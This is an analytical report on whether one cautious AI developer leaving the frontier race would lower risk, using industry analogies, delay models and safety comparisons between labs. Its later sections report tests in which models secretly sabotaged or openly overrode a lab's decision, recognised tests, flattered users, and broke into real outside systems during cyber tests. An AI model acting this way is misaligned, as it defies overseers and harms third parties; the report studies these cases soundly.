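In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, Harstad (2012) proposes that countries that want to protect the climate prevent leakage by buying the foreign deposits that are most expensive to exploit and leaving them untouched. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne, and these countries plan to cut their own mining, which would raise the price to $70. They first buy the foreign deposits that cost between $60 and $70 a tonne to mine. The owners sell cheaply because they could have made little profit from them. When the price rises, it makes no remaining foreign deposit newly profitable to mine, so the cut causes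 no leakage.

In practice, as Fæhn and colleagues point out, buyers and sellers may know different things about a deposit or fail to agree on a price. The plan also depends on nobody being able to create another coal seam. A developer that bought chips and left them idle would encourage factories to make more chips, unless they were already at full capacity. It might do better to pay weaker developers not to expand after it left, but checking that they kept that promise would be much harder than checking that a mine stayed closed.

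Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* explains that leakage also shrinks if customers cut back at the same time as producers. If both cut the same amount of oil, the price need not rise, and other producers have no new reason to pump more. An AI developer that left the race could not count on a matching fall in demand, because most of its customers would probably move to its rivals.

### Oil fields that changed hands

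An oil company can reduce its own emissions by selling a field, but the field keeps producing oil under its new owner. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, examined 3,000 oil and gas deals made between 2017 and 2021. In 15 percent of them, a company with environmental commitments sold to one without, according to Quartz's *Oil companies are selling assets in a way that harms the climate*.

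The best-known case is a Nigerian field that Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold to a private company. The new owner flared, or burned off, far more of the gas that came up with the oil. Midstream Business' *Oil and Gas M&A Threaten Emission Reduction Efforts* puts the increase at over 700 percent. But Gizmodo quotes a researcher as saying that flaring, apparently at the same field, "quadrupled", which is a 300 percent increase.

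Samuel Chang, Hans Christensen and Andrew McKinley studied such sales more systematically, using satellites to track flaring in North and West Africa by companies that had promised the World Bank to end routine flaring by 2030. When these companies sold fields to firms that had made no such promise, flaring rose by 70 percent according to *Filling the Governance Gap* (2024), by 153 percent according to ECGI's *Do corporate climate pledges actually clean up oil operations in Africa*, and by nearly 167 percent according to Chicago Booth Review's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time* (2025). The figures come from different versions of the same study, which covers only 11 such sales, so a small change in method could change the result a lot.

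If the buyers pumped about as much oil as the sellers would have, these increases imply that the sellers had a relative hazard between 0.37 and 0.59, counting only flaring. By that measure, the sellers were much safer than the buyers, and replacing them did real damage.

Yet these companies' flaring fell overall, because they sold only 6 percent of their holdings to firms outside the pledge and cut flaring by 35 to 41 percent at the fields they kept. The researchers don't claim that the pledge caused this cut, and better equipment may have helped. The study still offers some support for staying in a harmful business and running it better, particularly when the alternative is selling to a careless buyer. It doesn't compare staying with closing the fields.

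American oil and gas wells that are sold also go on to produce about as much as other wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, who followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, however, the new owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have sealed wells that no longer produced anything. Similarly, *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) found that factory pollution did not fall after companies sold their dirty plants to buyers under less environmental pressure, although the sellers' environmental ratings improved.

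Even a large fall in output may do little good if the remaining producers become more careless. After the United States imposed sanctions on Venezuela, the country's oil output fell by two thirds. Fioretti, FitzPatrick and Iaria (2026), in *The Environmental Costs of Sanctions*, found that gas flaring per barrel rose about 2.4 times, so total flaring fell by only about a fifth. Operators couldn't get spare parts or the imported liquid they needed to thin their heavy crude, so they neglected and overworked their equipment. Nobody withdrew for reasons of conscience here, but AI developers that were short of chips might similarly cut back on testing, which could cancel much of the benefit of doing less frontier work.

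### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter of protest and a few resigned. In June the company said it would not renew its contract, which ran until March 2019.

Google's Project Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and other contractors were already working on the project. By the end of 2019, press reports said that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's work. Amazon and Microsoft also received subcontracts. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's main software, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

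The Pentagon replaced Google within about a year, and the program became far larger than it was when Google left. It might have grown faster with Google's engineers, but nobody seems to have measured any delay. After the protest, Google adopted a rule against building AI for weapons, which it dropped in February 2025. By May 2026, Google was among the companies that the Pentagon signed up after excluding Anthropic.

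### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pulled back from face recognition within days of each other. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face-recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using its service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law governing it.

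Most police forces didn't need to look for a new supplier, because they already bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Amazon had few known police customers, and Microsoft said it had none in the United States. Clearview, which matches faces against billions of photos from the internet, kept selling. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it for nearly a million searches.

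Amazon and Microsoft wanted Congress to regulate facial recognition, but it passed no national law. Some cities banned police use, although San Francisco had done so in 2019, before the companies withdrew. Virginia restricted police use in 2021 and loosened the restrictions a year later. The companies' withdrawal may have helped campaigners in some places, but it took little technology away from the police.

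### Drugs for executions

Drug makers did far more to obstruct executions. Until 2011, American states generally began a lethal injection with sodium thiopental, an anesthetic. Hospira, its only American manufacturer, had planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira couldn't guarantee that, and it stopped making the drug in January 2011.

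States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital, within months. Its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, then made distributors agree not to supply prisons, and the European Union restricted exports of both drugs. By 2016, every manufacturer with federal approval to make a drug used in executions had moved to block sales for that purpose.

Some states turned to small pharmacies that mix drugs to order. Others used midazolam, a weaker sedative, and executions with it in Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona went visibly wrong in 2014. The substitute was more dangerous than the drug the manufacturers had withdrawn, just as AI work would be more dangerous if careless developers took it over from a careful one.

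Executions in the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. Shortages of execution drugs explain only part of the decline, because juries were passing fewer death sentences and executions had been falling since 1999. The effect of shortages is clearer in South Carolina, which executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, largely because it couldn't buy the drugs. In 2023 the state passed a law that kept suppliers' names secret, and it obtained pentobarbital within months. Nationally, executions rose to more than 40 in 2025.

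Drug manufacturers' refusal to supply drugs for lethal injections delayed executions in South Carolina for more than a decade but didn't end them. Refusing cost the manufacturers very little, because prisons bought tiny quantities compared with hospitals, and a company known for supplying executioners could lose much more business than it gained. By contrast, a frontier developer that left the race would give up most of its business.

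### Leaving or staying to exert influence

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a model of polluting companies to compare leaving a company with staying and trying to change it. "Exit" means investors sell their shares or customers stop buying, and "voice" means shareholders vote on what the company does. In the model, each company can pay a fixed cost to become clean, everyone knows how much harm its pollution does, and some people give at least a little weight to the welfare of others.

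If most shareholders care even slightly about others, voice (voting to change what the company does) achieves the best result for society. Suppose that becoming clean costs a company $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company loses $100 if it cleans up, while society gains a net $200 million. Even a shareholder who values a dollar to others at only a thousandth of a cent would value that gain at $2,000, and so would vote to clean up. This assumes that the vote is binding and that each shareholder owns only a small part of any company.

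Exit is weaker than voice because when responsible investors sell, the share price falls and selfish investors buy, which undoes some of the effect. Only people who care a great deal will leave, and if even they wouldn't pay for most of the cleanup themselves, nobody leaves. Exit can also do harm, because it may force a company to clean up when the cost exceeds the benefit. But if most shareholders are purely selfish, voice achieves nothing and exit is more effective.

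This result is a weaker argument than it might seem for a cautious developer to stay in the race to influence others. Anthropic has no vote at OpenAI or Google. It can influence them through competition, example and lobbying, but the model covers none of these. People also disagree widely about how dangerous frontier AI is, and shareholders who care about others but think the danger is small would vote to continue.

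The model fits researchers somewhat better, since Broccardo and colleagues argue that a boycott by workers resembles one by consumers. Google's employees had no binding vote on Project Maven, but the company needed them and gave in to their demands. This did not change what the Pentagon did. Researchers at a frontier developer could probably persuade it to stop some of its work in the same way, but they would also face the problem that rivals could do that work instead.

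### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The history of execution drugs suggests that the number of suppliers who refuse matters more than the total number of suppliers. When Hospira stopped, states found another drug within months. The lasting shortage came only when other manufacturers refused too. Frontier AI also has few leading suppliers, but any one of them could serve many of a departing developer's customers, so the exit of a single developer would resemble Hospira's in early 2011.

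Scarce inputs slow replacement only if the departing firm keeps them out of use. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce, but an ordinary exit would release them to rivals. A developer that paid to keep its chips idle would resemble Norway more closely. If each 1 percent rise in the price of frontier computing increased rivals' supply by only 0.1 percent and reduced demand by 0.5 percent, leakage would be about 17 percent. Both elasticities are invented, but it is plausible that supply would respond little to price while chip factories are at full capacity. If the developer instead resold its computing capacity, rivals could expand without waiting for new chips, and leakage would be much higher.

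Law can make a withdrawal more effective or undo it. European export controls reinforced drug makers' refusal to supply drugs for executions, while South Carolina used a secrecy law to get around it. No government has capped what the remaining AI developers may train if one leaves. When the Pentagon lost access to Claude, it looked for other suppliers, much as the states had looked for other drugs. A developer's exit might prompt new laws by signaling how worried it was.

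A developer leaving the race could sell its assets or retire them. The African oil fields and American wells suggest that selling to a less careful owner keeps the work going with fewer precautions. An AI developer can delete its models and leave rented chips idle for as long as it can pay for them, but it can't keep its staff out of the field. Frontier AI therefore only partly meets the condition that a departing firm can retire its assets, and only if the developer is willing to pay to do so.

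A leading developer's exit could have more effect than Google's withdrawal from Maven because there would be much more work to replace. Google gave up a small contract that other firms could easily take on. Replacing a developer with perhaps a third of the world's frontier effort would take an enormous amount of money, computing power and skilled work, even with the departing firm's resources on the market.

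*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people underestimate how often society holds back valuable technology. Its examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries have also mostly avoided genetically modifying people, without explicit agreement between governments.

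These examples are good evidence that profitable technologies do not always get built. They are weaker evidence that one developer withdrawing on its own would help, because most of the restraint came from laws, professional rules or stigma that applied to everyone in the field. Grace also lists cases where restraint succeeded without counting those where it failed, and says that the economic value of some of the technologies is a guess.

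One of Grace's examples did begin with a single scientist holding back. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumor virus into bacteria, after colleagues warned it might be dangerous. Three years later, Berg and other leading scientists called for a temporary halt to some kinds of genetic engineering, and researchers around the world largely complied. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and the US government issued its own the following year. But most of these researchers worked at universities and depended on public funding, and the first big genetic-engineering company, Genentech, did not exist when the halt began. The leading AI companies would have far more to lose by following a competitor's example.

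## How much time one developer's withdrawal buys

A developer's exit could delay frontier progress even if rivals eventually replaced everything it did, because they might first have to catch up with it. That delay is at most about the time gap between the leader and the next firm, unless the other firms relied on the departing firm's work.

The expected delay is shorter still because nobody knows in advance which of several close competitors will be first. Suppose three developers are each equally likely to reach a dangerous capability at any point in the next twelve months, independently of one another. The first arrival then comes after three months on average. With two developers it comes after four, so one developer's withdrawal delays it by an average of one month. The withdrawal causes a delay only if that developer would have been first, which happens in a third of cases, and the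 delay then averages three months.

One month would be too little in the earlier race example, where the cautious firm's exit had to gain from almost two months to ten and a half months to leave overall risk unchanged.

### How far apart the developers are

Amodei puts the leading American companies a few months apart and usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. It also estimates that if every American company halted, Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms American companies discovered. The difference between that year and the current lead roughly measures how much Chinese developers depend on American companies. If only one company left, it would gain few of those extra months, because Chinese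 developers could keep copying the others.

All of these are informed judgments based on what people can see from outside a company. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a rival that looks three months behind could be level or six months behind.

The gap with China may also be changing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to distill. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that China could make up much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

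Parrack considers computing power a more durable advantage than a few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and one leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to computing power, so Parrack guesses that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both started from equally capable models. A lab with that advantage could pause for a while and then regain its lead, but Anthropic has no such advantage over Google.

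### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

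In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests a delay by one developer would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The figure is so small because research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can run experiments, look for better training methods and keep improving the models they already have. The next training run starts later, but it can use all the improvements made during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this "algorithmic overhang" as a reason not to delay training itself.

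Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days sets progress back about two and a half days. The 6 percent figure was chosen to match Lifland's result, not taken from the model behind it. If the new model would make research 50 percent faster, the same wait would set progress back three weeks. A delay like this therefore gains more time when each new model speeds up research much more than the previous one.

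One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic was giving up even six weeks, since it might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent that time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, according to Amodei, which could slow it more than the delay.

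The estimate of 2 to 3 days is poor evidence of how much time a developer's exit would buy. A developer that leaves the race ends its research as well as its next training run, so the gap between it and the next firm is a better guide. The estimate also leaves out what the delay is used for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the benefit could be much larger than a few days' progress.

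### Waiting before a new model does research

As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would gain more time than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to see how waits would affect when superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, arrives. For comparison, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of limiting companies to using at most 15 percent of their computing power to make models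 more capable, starting in January 2027.

| Measure | Who acts | What it delays | Median or central estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay (Lifland) | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| | | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Anthropic | Superintelligence | 37 days |
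| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | All frontier companies | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | All frontier companies | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 percent cap (Larsen and Dean) | All frontier companies | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 1 year |

The column on who acts follows the promise or proposal behind each estimate. The 14-day figures seem to be delays to a leading developer's own progress. If OpenAI or Google was only weeks behind and skipped the wait, it could overtake that developer, and the frontier would be delayed by less than the table shows. The longer waits and the cap avoid this problem within the United States because every American company would have to obey them. But Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027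 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock find longer delays than Lifland does, partly because superintelligence comes later than the other milestones, so the wait has more time to take effect. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same model.

A wait delays progress by less than many people would expect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But a repeated wait can still cost more than its own length. Let *A*(*t*) be the capability of the newest model at time *t*, and suppose research advances in proportion to the capability of the model that was newest *w* months earlier:

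> d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*(*t* − *w*)

With no wait, capability grows exponentially. If *k* is set so that capability doubles every six months, three doublings take 18 months. A 60-day wait stretches each doubling to about 7.2 months and all three to 21.7, a delay of nearly four months. A 14-day wait adds about four weeks to the total. The wait means that a weaker model helps to build each new one, so the new one arrives later and delays the next. The results are close to Gould and Bostock's, but partly by luck, because the six-month doubling time and the number of doublings are invented.

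In this calculation, a wait is more effective when growth is faster. If capability would otherwise double every three months, a 60-day wait lengthens each doubling by 39 percent instead of 21. The AI Futures Project likes this feature of waiting periods, since fast takeoffs are more dangerous. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) prefer to combine waits with a cap on research computing, because a cap slows development immediately while a wait has more effect later.

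The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks two weeks is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting fourteen days for each would add up to 84 days if research stopped completely each time. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because research continues during the waits.

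The value of these delays depends on how long safety research needs. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's hope that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Their 126-day delay would be about a third of one year. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low will take many years, and that the United States can't gain that much time alone because its lead over China is far too short. Larsen and Dean doubt that even the one-year delay from their cap would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

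### The case for a delay of years

In an online discussion of whether Anthropic should stop alone, one participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later. On this view, most other developers are imitating the leaders or pursuing approaches that won't work. For example, many people had experimented with training models to reason at length, but other companies invested heavily only after OpenAI released o1. Another participant said that breakthroughs often come from a few people working on an unpopular idea. In this participant's view, if Alec Radford hadn't led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, it might have been a long time before anyone else pursued the idea.

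People who expect short delays assume that many teams can find the next method, or at least recognize it quickly. DeepSeek's work after o1 shows how fast a capable team can follow once somebody has proved that an idea works, but people who expect long delays wouldn't dispute that. Google's history with the transformer is better evidence for long delays, because Google had plenty of money and computers, yet a much smaller lab was the first to see how far the idea could go.

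The AI Futures Project's estimate for China can help check the estimated delay of five to ten years. Suppose a dangerous capability is 18 months away for the leaders. If they all stop, the followers take a year to reach today's frontier and then have to cover the remaining distance by themselves. To arrive five years late, they would have to progress from there at about 27 percent of the leaders' speed, or about 14 percent for a ten-year delay. Parrack's estimate of the advantage from computing power implies a speed of about 53 percent and a delay of a little over two years. The rest of the delay would have to come from a shortage of people with the right ideas.

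That shortage may be real, but Meta and xAI would still be in the race. They would have far more chips than most Chinese developers, and some of the leaders' researchers would want to work for them. Five years therefore looks too long unless most of those researchers left the field, and two years seems easier to defend.

Neither figure measures what one exit would gain, because successive exits don't add equal delays. In the earlier example, three developers might each succeed at any time in the coming year. If nobody else could succeed for five years, the first exit gains one month on average, the second two months, and the third four and a half years. So someone can consistently believe that all three leaving would cause a long delay and that any one of them leaving would have little effect. The participant who made the five-to-ten-year guess valued a single exit mainly as a step toward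 getting all three to stop.

The argument about rare talent also depends on where the talent goes. If Anthropic employs a few people who would make the next breakthrough if it stayed open, its closure gains a lot of time if they retire, but almost none if OpenAI soon hires them.

### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has twice held back a model it could have released, which gives a rough check on how quickly others catch up. It had a working version of Claude by summer 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the public got a broadly similar assistant three to five months later.

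Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the commercial race by those few months. It delayed frontier development much less, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, in August. Public releases can also be a poor guide to the gap between two companies. OpenAI released no product like Claude until November, but its technology was probably already as good as Anthropic's or better.

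A less exact estimate comes from Claude Mythos Preview, the model that finds software flaws, which Anthropic's researchers were using by March 2026. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". By July, OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face. If that counts as catching up, it took about four months or less. The comparison is loose because breaking into a company with a large group of agents is a different task from searching code for flaws, and OpenAI's agents may have had the ability for some time before they used it.

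Anthropic itself released two newer models in June, so it kept its most capable work from the general public for only a few months. Its researchers could use the withheld model throughout. A developer that left the race would stop using such models for research and would not build their successors, but the two cases suggest that a rival would be doing this work a few months later.

OpenAI's recent troubles are another partial test. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might have avoided these setbacks and been no slower overall. The setbacks also show that the frontier can keep advancing when one of its leaders loses time, since Anthropic was improving its models faster than ever over much of the same period.

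### What a month is worth when AI speeds up research

The evidence for that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

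The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the difference both concern measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference may therefore not mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

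Outsiders can't determine how much time one developer's withdrawal would buy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. If the information could do that, Anthropic's rivals don't yet know everything it knows, and they might need longer to replace its work than the small gap between released models suggests. The redactions are only weak evidence of this, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets.

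Faster progress reduces the calendar time gained when a leading developer exits. Suppose the runner-up is behind by an amount of progress that would have taken four months a year ago. If AI now doubles the runner-up's speed, it can catch up in two months, so the leader's exit gains half as much time as it would have then, even though the gap between the two companies' models is the same.

But each of those months may be worth more. If AI doubles the speed of safety research too, two months of delay allow as much safety work as four did before. The delay loses some of its value if safety research speeds up less than capabilities research. That seems more likely for now, because METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and much of safety research is working out what to test for. This could change as models improve. The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late in a takeoff is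 worth the most, because the AI systems available then could do much more of the safety work.

How much time remains also matters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is roughly 2 to the power 0.8, which attributes 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale. All of the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down much. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source, so the doubts about its measurements also apply to their dates.

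If they are right, a three-month delay would be a large part of the time left to prepare. The gap between the leading companies could also grow. If one company automated its research and doubled its speed again while the runner-up continued at its current pace, then after six months the runner-up would need another six to reach the leader's position. If the leader stopped then, it would gain much more time than by stopping today, when the runner-up is close enough to take over almost at once.

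This is the best argument about timing for a cautious developer to stay in the race now and stop later. It resembles Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead, though a delay that ends when the lead is gone can't gain more time than the lead allows. The company also has to race to build a lead worth giving up, and Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". It would then have to stop when its advantage was most valuable, while investors and perhaps a government urged it to continue.

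## How much safer the cautious developer is, and what its presence does for others

A delay of a month or two helps only if the developers who finish instead aren't much more dangerous than the one that left. The relative hazard, *q*, measures that difference. An exit could also change how carefully the remaining developers work, which is the *x* in the effort calculation. Nobody has measured either number, but there is some evidence about both.

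### Grades from outside experts

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
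| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

Anthropic leads OpenAI and Google by the most in governance. It is barely ahead in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and slightly behind OpenAI in risk assessment. Existential safety and risk assessment are probably the areas closest to the dangers this report considers.

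The scores are school grades, and nothing shows that moving from a D to a C removes as much danger as moving from a C to a B, so the gaps between companies may not measure relative hazard. On the overall scores, Anthropic's shortfall from a perfect 4 is 72 percent of the average shortfall for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On existential safety alone, it is about 95 percent.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A secretive developer could therefore be as safe as Anthropic and score much worse. The institute doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely reveal it.

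A developer can become safer relative to a rival without taking more care, if the rival gets worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 points. By the following July, xAI had dropped to seventh, while Anthropic's score had barely changed. xAI may have fallen partly because it didn't answer the survey this time.

### How the models behave in tests

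In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in simulated situations to check for misuse, flattery, sabotage and attempts at self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved best, but three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. The Claude models were more cautious than those three but tended to flatter users. A single safety score for OpenAI would hide the differences between its models.

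Anthropic later used its own automated auditing tool to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5, and rated Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead. It cautioned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicates the comparison because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models from six developers simulated jobs in which the models could misbehave. In one, a fictional AI lab went ahead with an experiment that the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did so once, and ten other models, five of them Anthropic's, never did. Many models interfered openly instead, overriding their instructions but telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, and its successor,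 Opus 4.7, did it in 2.

Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still misbehave up to 16 percent of the time, at the 95 percent confidence level. They also refined the scenario by testing it on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may trigger misbehavior in those models more than in others. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

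*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared four developers' safeguards against deliberate misuse and found that the strongest, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, cost over a hundred times as much to defeat as the weakest. This gap doesn't separate Anthropic from OpenAI, and it matters less because attackers can pick the least protected model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it.

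Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another ranking, which combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It does not yet cover deception or malicious use of software tools, so a model could score very well and still sabotage its developer.

### Break-ins during tests

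Like OpenAI's agents, other developers' models attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. In a review published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. CNN reported that a Meta model had also broken into a company during a test, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

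OpenAI's incident looks the worst because so many agents coordinated it. But all four companies failed to contain models they knew were good at hacking. These incidents are the strongest evidence that Anthropic isn't much safer than its main rivals when it comes to accidents of this kind.

Counting incidents wouldn't settle how much safer the cautious developer is, because outsiders don't know how many tests each company ran. Four break-ins in 40,000 tests would be half the rate of one break-in in 5,000. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also appear to have more accidents than one that doesn't look.

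### A rough figure for relative hazard

None of this evidence shows how likely a catastrophe is. The tests cover today's models, while the worst dangers come from later ones. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no way to check which test scores predict one. A company's behavior under extreme pressure may also matter more than anything a test of its models could measure.

The estimates of relative hazard here are judgments rather than measurements, but the evidence limits which values are reasonable. A relative hazard of 0.2 against OpenAI would be hard to defend because the two companies have similar grades for risk assessment and existential safety, similar safeguards against misuse, and similar accidents. About 0.85 against OpenAI and Google seems a fair guess, and anything from 0.7 to 1 is defensible. The gap is probably larger against xAI and the developers of open-weight models,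 where 0.5 is plausible.

The overall figure, *q*, then depends on who takes over the departing developer's work. If OpenAI and Google took on 80 percent of the work rivals recaptured from Anthropic and less careful developers took on 20 percent, *q* would be about 0.75. If the less careful developers took on 40 percent, perhaps because SpaceX got its chips back and used them for Grok, *q* would be about 0.66. If rivals don't otherwise change their behavior, an exit lowers risk only while the recapture rate is below *q*.

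They might change it, though. Suppose *q* is 0.75, the developer accounts for 30 percent of frontier effort, and rivals take up half of that effort when it leaves. Its exit would lower risk by about 8 percent, but that gain would disappear if each unit of rivals' work became 9 percent more dangerous. If rivals took up 70 percent, a 1.6 percent increase in danger would be enough to cancel the gain. A small influence on rivals can therefore matter more than a large difference in the developer's own safety.

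### What rivals copied

Three months after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write frameworks of their own.

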